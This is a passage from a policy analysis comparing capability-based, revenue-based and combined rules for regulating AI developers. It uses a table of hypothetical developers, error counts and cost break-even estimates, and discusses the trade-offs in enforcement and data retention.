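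Of the three rules, one imposes only capability duties, on developers of dangerous models. Another imposes only conduct duties, on any developer that earns money from adverts. The combined rule imposes capability duties on developers of dangerous models and conduct duties on those that optimise for engagement or take third-party payment.

| Developer | Duties it should have | Capability alone | Revenue source alone | Combined rule |
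|---|---|---|---|---|
| University biology model | Capability | Capability | None | Capability |
| Advertising-funded frontier assistant | Both | Capability | Conduct | Both |
| Subscription companion app | Conduct | None | None | Conduct |
| Advertising-funded recipe bot | None | None | Conduct | Conduct |
| Enterprise-only frontier lab | Capability | Capability | None | Capability |
| Non-profit releasing frontier weights | Capability | Capability | None | Capability |
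| Errors out of 12 | | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The revenue rule does badly because four of the six systems are dangerous for reasons unrelated to advertising. The capability rule misses the conduct duties for the assistant and the companion app. The combined rule misclassifies only the recipe bot.

These totals hold only if measurement is perfect. A capability rule based on training compute would miss the biology model, which might need very little compute. That would add one error each to the capability rule and the combined rule. The combined rule would also miss the companion app if the regulator could not prove what the start-up optimised it for. With both problems, the capability rule and the combined rule would each make three errors.

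A rule based on capability alone would omit conduct duties for an assistant that perhaps a billion people use, while the combined rule would impose needless duties on a recipe bot. Some omissions are also harder to correct than others. A regulator can order the companion app to change next month but cannot recall the non-profit's weights. This counts heavily against the revenue rule, which would have let the non-profit release them untested.

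Other rules divide the six differently. A tax like Austria's, which exempts companies with less than €750 million in worldwide turnover, would probably apply to the assistant and spare the recipe bot, but it would not cover the companion app. Goutbeek's choice also spares the recipe bot. A combined rule could borrow from him by exempting developers with labelled adverts from most conduct duties if they show that their products do not handle emotional conversations and that nobody pays for a place in the answers. The recipe bot would pass, but it would rightly fail if a maker of stock cubes paid to have its brand appear in the soup recipes.

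### What the combined rule would cost

The most obvious cost falls on developers of harmless products. Suppose the conduct duties cover 1,000 chatbots in a country, and 100 of them each do $5 million of harm a year, for a total of $500 million. If the duties cost $20,000 a year per chatbot, the total is $20 million, and the rule breaks even if it prevents 4% of the harm. At $200,000 per chatbot, it would have to prevent 40%, which is a lot to expect of any disclosure or break reminder. The basic conduct duties therefore have to be cheap, with expensive ones such as long-conversation testing kept for products with many users or clear signs of trouble.

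The rule also requires two kinds of expertise. People who can judge whether a model would help someone make a toxin seldom investigate misleading sales practices. JCOTS reports that Virginia has no agency with the technical skill to carry out an AI law, and that state attorneys general, who would enforce most chatbot laws, are often short of staff. Europe is moving towards something like a combined rule through separate laws, with the AI Act covering capability and the Digital Fairness Act covering conduct, so several authorities may regulate an advertising-funded assistant there at once.

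Those authorities may want opposite things. A developer needs to keep and connect conversations to catch someone assembling an attack over many sessions, but a regulator may want a chatbot to forget them so that it cannot exploit what people confide. The KIDS Act's proposed rule on memory allows an exception for safety, because a chatbot that forgets a child's mention of suicide the night before may miss the danger the next day. A combined rule for adults would need similar exceptions, and each would give a developer a justification for keeping data that its advertisers would also like it to have.
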